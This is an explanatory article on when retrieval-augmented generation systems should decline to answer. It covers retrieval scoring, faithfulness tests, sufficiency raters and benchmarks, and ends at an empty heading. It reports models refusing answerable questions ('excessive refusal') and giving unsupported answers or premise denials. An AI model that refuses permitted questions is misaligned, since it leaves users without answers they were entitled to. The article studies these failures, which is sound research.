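# Declining to answer when retrieved sources are insufficient: refusal and faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation

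## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how it still invents answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers questions from a chosen collection of documents. A search program looks through the collection for passages on the question. The model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer from the passages. Organisations use RAG mostly for material the model could not have learned in training because it is private (a staff manual, the lecture notes of a course) or too recent. RAG also gives the reader a source to check the answer against.

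RAG reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. If the passages lack the fact that the question asks for, a good system replies that it has no basis for an answer, which is called refusal or abstention. Language models often write a confident answer instead. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 fairly small models to reply "unanswerable" in this situation, but every one of them still answered at least 40% of the questions. Engineers can train or instruct a model not to do this, but it will then usually refuse some questions that it could have answered.

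### One question, step by step

In an invented example, a company loads its staff handbook into a RAG system. The handbook contains the sentence "Employees receive 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service", but nothing about parental leave for contractors. A user asks how much parental leave contractors get.

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, divide RAG into an index process, which engineers typically run while building the system, and a query process, which runs for every question. To index the handbook, a program cuts it into short passages, or chunks. A very short chunk may leave out something the answer depends on, and a long one brings in text unrelated to the question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut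 the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

When the question arrives, a program called a retriever scores the passages against it. Keyword search, for which the standard formula is BM25, gives a passage a high score if it shares words with the question, above all rare words. Embedding search turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers (a vector), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and scores a passage by how close its vector lies to the question's. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but keyword search has trouble finding that passage because the word "villain" isn't in the question. Embedding search can match the two. Their score is

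sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

where E_Q turns the question q into a vector of 768 numbers, E_P does the same for the passage p, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The computer can work out all the passage vectors in advance, so at question time it only has to convert the question. Many systems run both searches and merge the results, and some add a reranker, a second model that rereads the best candidates and puts them in a new order.

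The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where the engineer chooses k, often five or ten. It pastes these passages, called the context, next to the question in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model then writes its reply. If k is three, the context for the contractor question might contain the sentence on employees' parental leave, a paragraph on how contractors submit invoices, and a paragraph on sick leave.

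### Why retrieval returns something even when there is nothing to find

None of those three passages answers the question, and nothing in the retrieval step flags the problem. The score measures how much a passage resembles the question, so there will be a top three however poor the candidates are. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold the requested page. Semantic search has no equivalent. In one of their examples, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the context holds one passage that names the director and another that mentions an award the film won in 2019. Both passages are on topic, but neither gives the director's birth year.

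The obvious fix is to withhold passages that score below a cut-off from the model. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search for information, shows why the cut-off is hard to choose. For one well-aimed query, a cut-off of 0.60 let three passages through and a cut-off of 0.65 let through only the best. At 0.70 the search returned nothing, because the best passage had scored 0.697. A much lower cut-off lets passages through whatever the query. A cut-off probably wouldn't help with the contractor question, because a sentence about parental leave at the same company looks very much like an answer to it.

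That resemblance also makes the passage more harmful than an irrelevant one. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared several ways of filling the context with passages that lack the answer. Models were good at declining when the passages were random and off-topic. They gave unsupported answers more often when keyword or embedding search had picked the passages, because these were about the right subject. So when a collection doesn't contain the answer, a good retriever supplies the passages most likely to mislead the model.

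### Where a wrong answer comes from

After the retrieved passages are added to the prompt, an answer can go wrong because the passages lack the needed evidence, because the model misinterprets the evidence they contain, or because it fills gaps with information from its training.

Evidence can be missing from a prompt because the collection doesn't contain the fact or because the retriever failed to find it, and the prompt looks the same either way. Barnett and colleagues list both among their failure points, along with a variant in which the search finds the right passage but a later step drops it to keep the prompt short. Retrieval misses are common even under favorable conditions. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 700 questions from individual passages of a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*. Their retriever ranked the right passage among its top five for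 91.0% of the questions, leaving the model without the source passage for the rest. A difference in wording alone can determine whether the right passage is retrieved. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, describes two queries about the same patient and condition, one saying "severe nausea" and the other "hyperemesis gravidarum". The collection held the right treatment guidance, but only one query retrieved it, while the other retrieved a definition and a study exercise.

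Real gaps in the collection are also common. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed questions that a company's privacy policy left unanswered. Among those that were relevant and clearly worded, 95.7% asked for something that a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover. The contractor question is likewise a reasonable one that the handbook's writers didn't address.

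A model can also misread the retrieved text, even when it includes the right passage. Barnett and colleagues say this typically happens when the context contains too much noise or passages that contradict each other. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the context held enough information to construct an answer, and found that models got a fair number wrong even when it did, which better retrieval can't fix. A model can also misread a context that has no answer in it, for instance by applying the employees' 16 weeks to contractors.

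Whatever the prompt contains, the model can also draw on its parametric knowledge, which is everything it learned in training and stored in its weights. For the contractor question, that knowledge includes many other companies' leave policies, from which the model can easily produce a typical-looking figure.

An engineer can rarely tell from the reply alone which fault produced it, and has to check the context the model was given. If the answer isn't in the context, the fault is in the retrieval or the collection, and the model should have declined. If the answer is in the context, the model failed to use it.

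### Three replies to the contractor question

The replies below are as invented as the handbook.

| Reply | Kind of reply | Relation to the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Contractors get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service." | Invented answer | The passages give this rule for employees only |
| "The company has no parental leave for contractors." | Unsupported denial | No passage rules such leave out |
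| "The passages I found give parental leave for employees but not for contractors, so I can't tell you what contractors get. Your contract or the HR team may have the answer." | Proper refusal | Every claim about the passages is correct |

The denial is the easiest of these to mistake for good behaviour, because it sounds cautious and contains no made-up number. But the handbook doesn't support it, and a contractor who believes it may never ask for leave that the company does offer. This error is called a premise denial, which means the model asserts without support that something named in the question doesn't exist.

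Thakur and colleagues print model replies of all three kinds. One question asked how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides in *Minecraft*, an item whose wiki page is newer than the documents the retriever could search. The correct answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context listed only other kinds of horse armor and didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, but an item can be missing from the available sources and still exist. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, answered 8. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as correct.

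Yes-or-no questions invite the same mistake. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) discusses the question "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", paired with a passage about the games that never mentions Australia. The annotators marked the question as unanswerable. A reader might infer from the omission that the answer is no, but the omission is weak evidence for that.

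The proper refusal's reference to "the passages I found" also matters. The reply "the handbook doesn't cover parental leave for contractors" would have made a claim about the whole handbook based on three passages, and the missing rule could be in an appendix that the retriever ranked eleventh. For the same reason, "unanswerable" is meaningful only if one specifies the sources, which could be the retrieved passages, the whole collection, or these plus the model's memory.

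### Unsupported answers and false answers

The company may give contractors 16 weeks, as it does employees, but the handbook neither confirms nor contradicts this. An answer is faithful if the context supports every claim in it, and factual if its claims are true, so the answer about contractors is unfaithful even if it happens to be factual. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the two kinds of failure "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination". It also describes an older division of unfaithful text into output that contradicts its source and output that can't be verified from it. The answer about contractors is unverifiable.

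An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the company raised employees' leave to 20 weeks last month and nobody has updated the handbook, the answer "employees get 16 weeks" is faithful to the handbook but wrong. An unfaithful answer can also be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls this "factual hallucination" and suggests it might even improve a summary.

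How often unsupported text is true depends heavily on the material. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined machine-written summaries of news articles and found that over 90% of the information the models had added from outside the article was wrong. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) found that a much higher share was correct. They tested three commercial RAG products, one of them made by their own employer, and included 18 trivia questions whose answers they had confirmed were missing from the documents. Over three rounds, the products answered these questions 74 times, and 45 of the answers were correct. The questions were about public facts, so the models could often answer from memory. With a private handbook, the training data almost certainly contains nothing about this company's contractors, so a correct answer would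 be luck. A system that looks reliable on public facts may therefore be answering without support from its documents, which will lead it to invent answers about private ones.

### Refusing for lack of evidence and refusing to do harm

People who use chatbots mostly know refusal as a response to harmful requests, such as when a model won't explain how to make a poison. A model can also refuse because it lacks evidence, which implies no objection to the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds, looking at abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. Refusals on grounds of harm fall under human values and don't depend on whether the model has the information. One can tell the two kinds apart by imagining that a passage with the full answer is added to the context. The model should then answer the contractor question but still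 refuse the request for a poison. From here on, "refusal" means a refusal for lack of evidence.

### Origins

The problem is older than RAG. In the first version of SQuAD, a widely used reading test from Stanford, every question had its answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a program could score well by picking whatever phrase seemed most related to the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" but doesn't name it, and the tempting answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which appears a few words later. The best program of the time scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of overlap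 with the reference answers, while humans scored 89.5. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. When programs and people wrongly answered the unanswerable questions, they gave the tempting answer about half the time.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied when a system should decline to answer because it is likely to be wrong. All the questions in their experiments had answers, unlike the SQuAD 2.0 questions that nobody could answer from the paragraph. The reason to decline was the model's own weakness, since it had trained on one kind of question and now faced others as well. They trained a second, small model to predict whether the first one's answer was right, and the system declined whenever the second model predicted an error. The system could then answer 56% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers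 correct, compared with 48% at the same accuracy when it relied on the first model's own confidence.

RAG got its name the same year from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Lewis and colleagues trained a Wikipedia retriever and a text-generating model together so that the system could draw on both the documents and the model's memory. On questions from real Google searches, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues reported this as an advantage over earlier systems, which could only copy phrases from the passages and would have scored zero in those cases. Six years later, Do Rosario and colleagues scored a correct answer that was missing from the retrieved passages at minus four points, the same as a wrong answer.

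## Why declining to answer can be the faithful response

Penalizing a correct answer makes sense only if a RAG system's answers have to be faithful to the documents it retrieves. Whether this requirement can also justify a refusal depends on how one defines faithfulness.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support by a test that any reader can apply. Take a statement s and some passages P. The statement is attributable to the passages if an ordinary reader would agree, with whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen, to the sentence

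"According to P, s."

A faithful answer is one whose every claim passes this test.

The statement first has to make sense on its own. In one of their examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The evaluator expands this to a full sentence about Harrison and the album *Wonderwall Music*, then compares it with a passage that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release month (November 1968). The claim passes, although the reader has to work out the age. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for checking a model's reasoning one step at a time, likewise counts a step as faithful if the passages support it directly or if it follows logically from them alone. So if the staff handbook gave contractors the same benefits as employees, "contractors get 16 weeks after one year" would be faithful, even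 if no single sentence contained it.

The test is strict about added information. One human-written answer in the data described "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a song from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage, which is about Liverpool's football club, names the musical but doesn't give the year. The answer failed because it included the year, even though the year is correct.

To check whether the test detects real use of a source, Rashkin and colleagues compared a small language model given the relevant document with a version given only the conversation. Among the answers that raters could understand, 87–88% passed with the document and 22–25% without it.

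Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the reply was relevant. When asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model listed the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and several other bands. The reply passed because the passage listed them too. The researchers therefore call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient for good text.

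### From the test to a refusal

Applied to the question about contractors' parental leave, the argument for declining runs as follows.

1. A reply is faithful only if the context supports every claim it makes about the subject.
2. This context supports no answer to the question.
3. Any answer would therefore contain an unsupported claim, so no answer is faithful.
4. A refusal makes no claim about the subject, so it can be faithful.

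Step 4 needs some care, because a refusal fails the test if it is applied word for word. The handbook doesn't support "According to the handbook, I can't tell you what contractors get", since it contains nothing about the system. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, settle this by stipulating that a refusal "contains no claims or citations". That is reasonable if "claims" means claims about parental leave, which is all the argument needs.

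The argument also doesn't fully establish that the system must decline. It rules out every answer, but the system could still make a supported statement that doesn't answer the question. "Employees get 16 weeks of paid parental leave" is fully supported by the handbook and would pass the test, as the list of bands did, but a contractor could easily take it for a yes. Declining becomes the only faithful option if the reply must also address the question.

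Step 2 can hold for only part of a question. Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. If someone asks about leave for both employees and contractors, the system should give the 16 weeks and decline only the part about contractors.

### A system that always declines

A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an unsupported claim. If faithfulness only means making no such claims, this program is perfectly faithful but useless. The definition must also require using the evidence when it is there.

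In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) pair each question with two nearly identical contexts, one that contains the answer and one in which they have removed, replaced or blurred the key fact. A model passes only if it answers correctly from the first and declines on the second, so a model that always declines or always answers scores zero.

Pairing contexts that contain the answer with contexts that don't exposes faults that testing only one kind would hide. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct declined on 88% of the contexts without the answer, but also on 48% of those with it. Qwen3.6-27B, with its reasoning mode on, had the opposite fault. It answered correctly on 81% of the contexts with the answer but declined on only 43% of those without it. The two models handled almost the same share of pairs correctly, 32% for Olmo and 34% for Qwen, while the best of the 39 models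 handled 64%.

Song and colleagues list "excessive refusal" among five types of hallucination, although a needless refusal may seem unhelpful rather than unfaithful, since the system hasn't made anything up. The label fits their standard refusal, which tells the user that the system couldn't find an answer in the search results. If the answer is in those results, the user has received false information about them. A bare "I can't help with that" makes no claim the user can check, so it can violate only the second duty.

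### What a refusal claims about the documents

A more specific refusal can be wrong in more ways. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered answerable questions and their contexts to introduce six kinds of defect, and told models to name the defect when they declined. The context might lack a needed fact, contradict itself, or contradict an assumption in the question. It might also leave the question's meaning ambiguous, or give information at the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income. In the sixth kind, the question asks for an opinion but the context holds only facts.

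Detecting that something is wrong turned out to be a separate skill from identifying the problem. On questions with a single source document, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason just 54.1% of the time. It also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered, so much of its apparent skill at spotting defects was a general tendency to refuse.

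The reason a system gives for declining matters because it tells the user what to do next. If an employee handbook has no rule for contractors, the user can ask HR, but if it has two conflicting rules, somebody has to correct it. A system that reports a conflict when the rule is missing is right to decline, but it makes a false claim about the handbook. The riskiest reason to give is "Your question rests on a false assumption." This is accurate if the context contradicts the assumption, but if the context doesn't mention it, the system is denying the premise without support.

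An engineer can check these claims by reading the retrieved passages. This is a good reason for refusals to identify what is missing, even though a vague refusal is harder to fault.

### Correct answers from memory

The *Carousel* answer gives a true date but still fails the "according to" test. Such cases are common. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. The pattern persisted after they removed the questions that a model could answer with no context, so memory alone doesn't explain all of it. Apparently, an incomplete passage can give the model enough of a hint to fill in the rest.

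A strict rule against unsupported answers would block all these correct answers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the deployment, and researchers have proposed different policies. The invented replies below show how the policies differ on a public fact and a private one.

| Policy | "What year is *Carousel* from?" (the passage gives no year) | "How much parental leave do contractors get?" |
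| --- | --- | --- |
| Context only | "The passage mentions the musical but not its year." | "The passages give parental leave for employees but not for contractors." |
| Context and memory together | "1945." | "The passages give parental leave for employees but not for contractors, and I don't know this company's rule." |
| Labelled answer from memory | "The passage doesn't give the year. From general knowledge, it is 1945." | "The passages don't cover contractors. Many companies give them no paid leave, but I have no source for yours." |

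Song and colleagues require every claim to come from the documents, and RefusalBench judges refusals by the same context-only rule. The rule's main advantage is that readers can check every claim. Updating the documents also changes the answers, but it doesn't change a model's memory. And a refusal exposes a gap in the collection that a lucky guess would hide. Song and colleagues add that if evaluators give credit for correct claims that aren't in the documents, a model that relies on memory can outscore one that follows its instructions.

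Declining to answer when the retrieved sources are insufficient suits private collections, whose contents the model did not learn in training, and work such as law, in which people must be able to trace a statement to its source. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thomson*, a report on a model for legal, tax and journalistic work, that a very old precedent may still be binding while later rulings have superseded others. A model that relies on its training may well fail to distinguish a binding precedent from a superseded one.

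The policy is hard to enforce, though. Zhang and colleagues told all 39 models to answer only from the context, but every model still gave some correct answers that the context didn't support. In most model families, the larger models did this more. The instruction can also make models too cautious. When Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's context-only prompt on their *Minecraft* questions, models declined many that they should have answered.

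No system can keep the model's memory out entirely. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To connect the two, the reader has to add the times and also know that these three films make up the trilogy. In practice, "context only" means that the model may use memory to interpret the text but not to supply the fact the user asked for.

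Joren and colleagues say the ideal system answers whenever the context and the model's own knowledge are together enough, and otherwise abstains. Thakur and colleagues likewise count a refusal as correct only when both fail. The best argument for this policy is that most users want to know the year of the musical and don't care where the system found it. They will find it obtuse if the system refuses to give a well-known fact because five retrieved passages omit it. This is probably the right policy for a general assistant on public subjects, where mistakes do little harm and the model knows a lot.

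Letting a model answer from memory has a weakness, which is that nobody can inspect the memory. An engineer can read five passages and see that they don't contain the answer, but can't do the same with a model's weights, so the decision to decline rests partly on the model's own judgment of what it knows. Testing the policy also takes extra work. Thakur and colleagues had to check whether models could already answer the questions about new *Minecraft* features without retrieval. Users can't tell whether an answer came from the documents or from memory.

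**Labelled answers from memory.** *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the benchmark of that name) avoids this problem by making the model show which source it used. If the model judges the evidence sufficient, it quotes the supporting sentences and then answers. If not, it says that its reply comes from its own knowledge and may be wrong, and it may still offer a best guess. The user can then decide how far to trust the guess.

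The guess is still unfaithful by the "according to" test, but it isn't presented as supported by the documents, and the accompanying statement about the documents is true. The policy suits readers who can check the guess themselves, such as researchers or programmers, but it is less suitable for readers who tend to skip warnings. It is also risky when another program reads the output. Zhao and colleagues' format puts the final answer in its own marked field whether or not the evidence is sufficient, so a program that extracts only that field will drop the warning. Their training rewards the model for recognising insufficient evidence but doesn't score the guess that follows, so it does nothing to make the guesses more accurate.

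A context-only system is the safest choice for the staff handbook. The labelled reply in the table is honest, but its remark about what many companies do could easily discourage a contractor from asking HR.

### When the document is wrong

So far the documents have been silent on the question. They can also be false, and then faithfulness and truth pull in different directions. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a test of about 4,900 questions around three kinds of bad context:

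- **Unanswerable** (2,400 questions). The context is on topic but lacks the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009, and the passage has figures only for 2015. The correct reply is "unknown".
- **Inconsistent** (1,500). Different documents support different answers. In one, the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* has its real name, Richard Parker, and in another it is called William Shakespeare. The correct reply is "conflict".
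- **Counterfactual** (1,000). The context contradicts common knowledge. A multiple-choice question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage, which a language model wrote for the purpose, describes wood as magnetic. The correct reply is "wood is magnetic".

The argument for declining applies only to unanswerable questions. In the tiger example, each name passes the "according to" test for one of the documents, so a faithful system can report that the documents disagree. In the branch example, the context supports an answer, so the system has no grounds in the text for declining.

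The scores come from models released by September 2024 and are now dated, but they show the difficulty well. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the science questions right without a passage. When given the false passages, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat this as a failure of faithfulness, which is fair, since the prompt told the model to use only the context. But a parent whose child had asked about the branch would want the model to disregard the false passage.

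Newer models show the same gap. Zhang and colleagues included questions with both a true and a counterfactual context, and Gemma 4 31B gave the answer in the text 85% of the time when the context was true and 42% when it was counterfactual. Methods for improving a model's factual accuracy may widen the gap. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that these methods can make a model less faithful to its context.

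In medicine, models can also make the opposite error and trust the evidence too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced every mention of the treatment in real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from the trials how well the "treatment" worked. The models mostly accepted the evidence, even for heroin and mustard gas. One model reasoned that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material. When the models were told to be sceptical, none chose "uncertain" as much as 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the altered trials than for the real ones.

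Models resist a false passage about wood but accept one about heroin, probably because they have a stored answer to the question about the branch that competes with the passage. They have no stored result for a trial of heroin against a placebo, only grounds for suspicion, which evidence in the prompt seems to override. Without the trials in the prompt, the same models were more often uncertain.

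Part of the conflict disappears if the system attributes claims to their source. Repeating a passage's claim that a branch floats because wood is magnetic would be faithful but false, and adding "according to this passage" makes the reply true. But the attribution doesn't warn the reader that the passage is nonsense, which isn't good enough for a patient reading about heroin. Even a context-only system could use its memory to raise an objection, as long as it doesn't use it to supply the answer. When cocaine appeared as part of an HIV treatment in the medical study, one model called the substance toxic and questioned whether the article was reliable. Mo and colleagues leave open how improbable the evidence should be before a model objects. If the threshold is too low, the system will start disputing documents that are correct but newer than its training.

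## Deciding whether the retrieved text is sufficient

Before a system can decline for lack of evidence, someone or something has to judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient. Retrieval scores can't do this, because they measure only relevance. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that traces the "Page Not Found" error code to room 404 and asks which famous laboratory had that room. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while a passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient. Sufficiency depends on the question as well as the text, so the passage about mistyped addresses would be sufficient if the user had asked what can cause the error.

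### A definition that needs no correct answer

Joren and colleagues define sufficiency for a question Q and a context C. The context is sufficient if and only if

there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q, given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. This condition is too weak on its own. "16 weeks" is the right kind of answer to the question about contractors' parental leave, but the handbook gives that figure only for employees. Joren and colleagues' informal definition is the better guide in practice. It requires the context to contain all the information needed for a definitive answer.

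Retrieved text is sufficient if it can support some answer to the question. Judging this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which a live system doesn't have. The "according to" test, which researchers call entailment, instead checks whether the text supports a given answer.

It also means that a context with a wrong answer can be sufficient. A handbook that still lists 16 weeks of leave after the allowance rose to 20 is sufficient for an employee's question about leave, but it would fail a check for whether it entails the correct answer. Such a check can also fail because of the reference answer, as when two people share a name and the reference answer describes one while the context describes the other. Joren and colleagues wanted a label that doesn't depend on errors of this kind. As a result, even a perfect sufficiency check doesn't protect against a document with wrong information.

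*SURE-RAG* (2026) instead assigns a label (supported, refuted or insufficient) based on a proposed answer as well as the question and the evidence. In some of its test cases, only a name or date in the answer changes, which turns "supported" into "refuted", while Joren and colleagues' label would stay the same.

### Missing links and ambiguity

Many questions require the reader to combine facts. Under the definition, the context can still be sufficient for these questions, but not if the reader has to assume a link that the text leaves out. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about where Bob was born. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient, because a mother and son can be born in different places. The context becomes sufficient if it also names the mother as Alice and adds that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

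Either the question or the context can be ambiguous. The question "What sport does Mia play?" is ambiguous if the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it has an answer for whichever Mia the user means, but that doesn't justify answering for only one of them. A good reply would give both sports and say which Mia plays which.

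If the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the context says only that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas and clarifying the question wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. The context would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Joren and colleagues call the conclusion that Ali lives in France "almost certain", so they don't require a logical proof, and they let the reader use the common knowledge that no train runs from Texas to France.

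These rules still leave room for disagreement. Joren and colleagues' own automatic rater labelled the context insufficient for a question about "the spouse of a cast member" of *King of the Mountain*, because there were many cast members and nothing showed which one the user meant. That seems to conflict with the example of Mia. Anyone labelling such questions should choose a rule and write it down.

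### When the text supports only part of an answer

Song and colleagues' label requires the documents to support at least one claim in the reference answer. It often agrees with Joren and colleagues' label, but the two differ when the documents support only part of the reference answer or contradict it. Suppose the question is how much parental leave employees and contractors get, and the reference answer is 16 weeks for employees and 4 for contractors.

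| What the passages state | Joren and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees get 16 weeks, contractors get 4 | Sufficient | Answerable |
| Employees get 16 weeks; nothing on contractors | Insufficient | Answerable |
| Employees get 12 weeks, contractors get 2 (an old edition) | Sufficient | Unanswerable |
| Nothing on parental leave | Insufficient | Unanswerable |

Partial support causes problems under either label. A system that declines whenever the context is insufficient would withhold the 16-week figure, even though the handbook supports it. Song and colleagues would have the system answer, and they score its reply only on the reference claims that the documents contain. A reply that gives the figure without mentioning contractors would therefore get full marks for correctness, even though it doesn't tell the user that half the answer is missing.

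In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) avoids both problems by judging each part of a question separately. In one example, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether the student's grades are high enough. The assistant has material on only the degree and the English score, so it should answer those parts and decline the one about grades.

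### Using a language model as the rater

People can't read every context in a live system, so Joren and colleagues used a language model to rate whether each one is sufficient. They give the model the question, its date and the context. The prompt instructs it to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, including any assumptions in the user's question and any arithmetic, and to work through them before giving a 1 for sufficient or a 0 for insufficient. One version of the prompt also includes a worked example, which asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The context in the example is sufficient because it names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its years of operation as 1963 to 2001.

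To test the rater, human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts without using the reference answers. Joren and colleagues deliberately made the set hard by including many contexts that mention the person or thing in the question but don't answer it.

| Rater | Accuracy | Share of its "sufficient" labels that were right | Share of sufficient contexts it found | Needs a reference answer |
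| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Search for the reference answer's wording | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

The entailment model missed more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts. This fits the definition, since a context can be sufficient even if it supports an answer other than the reference. Searching for the answer's wording worked better than one might expect, but it would miss George Harrison's age, which the reader has to calculate from two dates. And if contractors did get 16 weeks, the search would find "16 weeks" in the sentence about employees and wrongly classify the context as sufficient.

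FLAMe has a small input limit, so Joren and colleagues split the context into pieces and labelled the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. This will tend to mislabel a context as insufficient when the supporting facts are spread across pieces. The FLAMe prompt printed in their appendix has the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" swapped, so anyone who copies it should check it first.

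An accuracy of 93.0% on 115 cases means eight errors, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also a 2024 model. Later researchers ran the same prompt on other models and harder material and got worse results.

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran it on GPT-4o. Accuracy ranged from 59.5%, on a hard version of the MuSiQue dataset and on questions about Reddit posts, to 87.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia. They found that the rater struggled when a question required an inference. For example, when asked about the purpose of a business grant, the model rated the context insufficient, although the context described what the scheme enabled local authorities to do.

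Their alternative is to prompt a model five times to identify what information is missing, take the most typical reply, and have a second model check whether that information is absent. This beat the original prompt on nine of the eleven datasets. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 69.5% against the original prompt's 82.9% on SQuAD 2.0 and 57.6% against 78.1% on FaithEval's unanswerable questions. The checking model accepts "reasonable inferences" as evidence, which probably makes it too likely to judge a passage sufficient when the passage only comes close to answering the question.

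Some of the errors are arguable. One question is how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour, and according to the context, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run the model classified the context as sufficient, and in another it classified it as insufficient because the figure covers all the band's earnings. The dataset's label is "sufficient", but the second classification seems right.

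In the most recent comparison, Chen and colleagues pair a sufficient context with an insufficient one from the same example. A method gets one point if it scores the sufficient context higher and half a point for a tie. With Joren and colleagues' prompt, GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, averaged 0.784 over six datasets. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 0.540, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For a rater that only outputs yes or no, the score equals the share of correct labels, because a tie means that exactly one of the two labels is right. GPT-6 Luna thus got about 78% right, well below the 93% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached on the 115 cases. Most of the difference probably comes from the material, since these datasets contain many near misses.

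Chen and colleagues' own method, RINSE, averaged 0.837 and takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. It adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and whether a small model's internal state resembles its usual state when the evidence is sufficient. RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna comes partly from how the methods were scored, because RINSE gives graded scores, which rarely tie. An engineer would still need to choose a cut-off to turn those scores into a yes or no. On SQuAD 2.0, RINSE scored lower than GPT-6 Luna, at 0.684 against 0.799.

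A rater can also identify what information is missing, so that the system can search for it. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to do this and to judge sufficiency from the context alone. For example, if the question is where the director of *Home Alone* was born and the context only names him as Chris Columbus, the missing item is his country of birth.

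### Labels that come with a dataset

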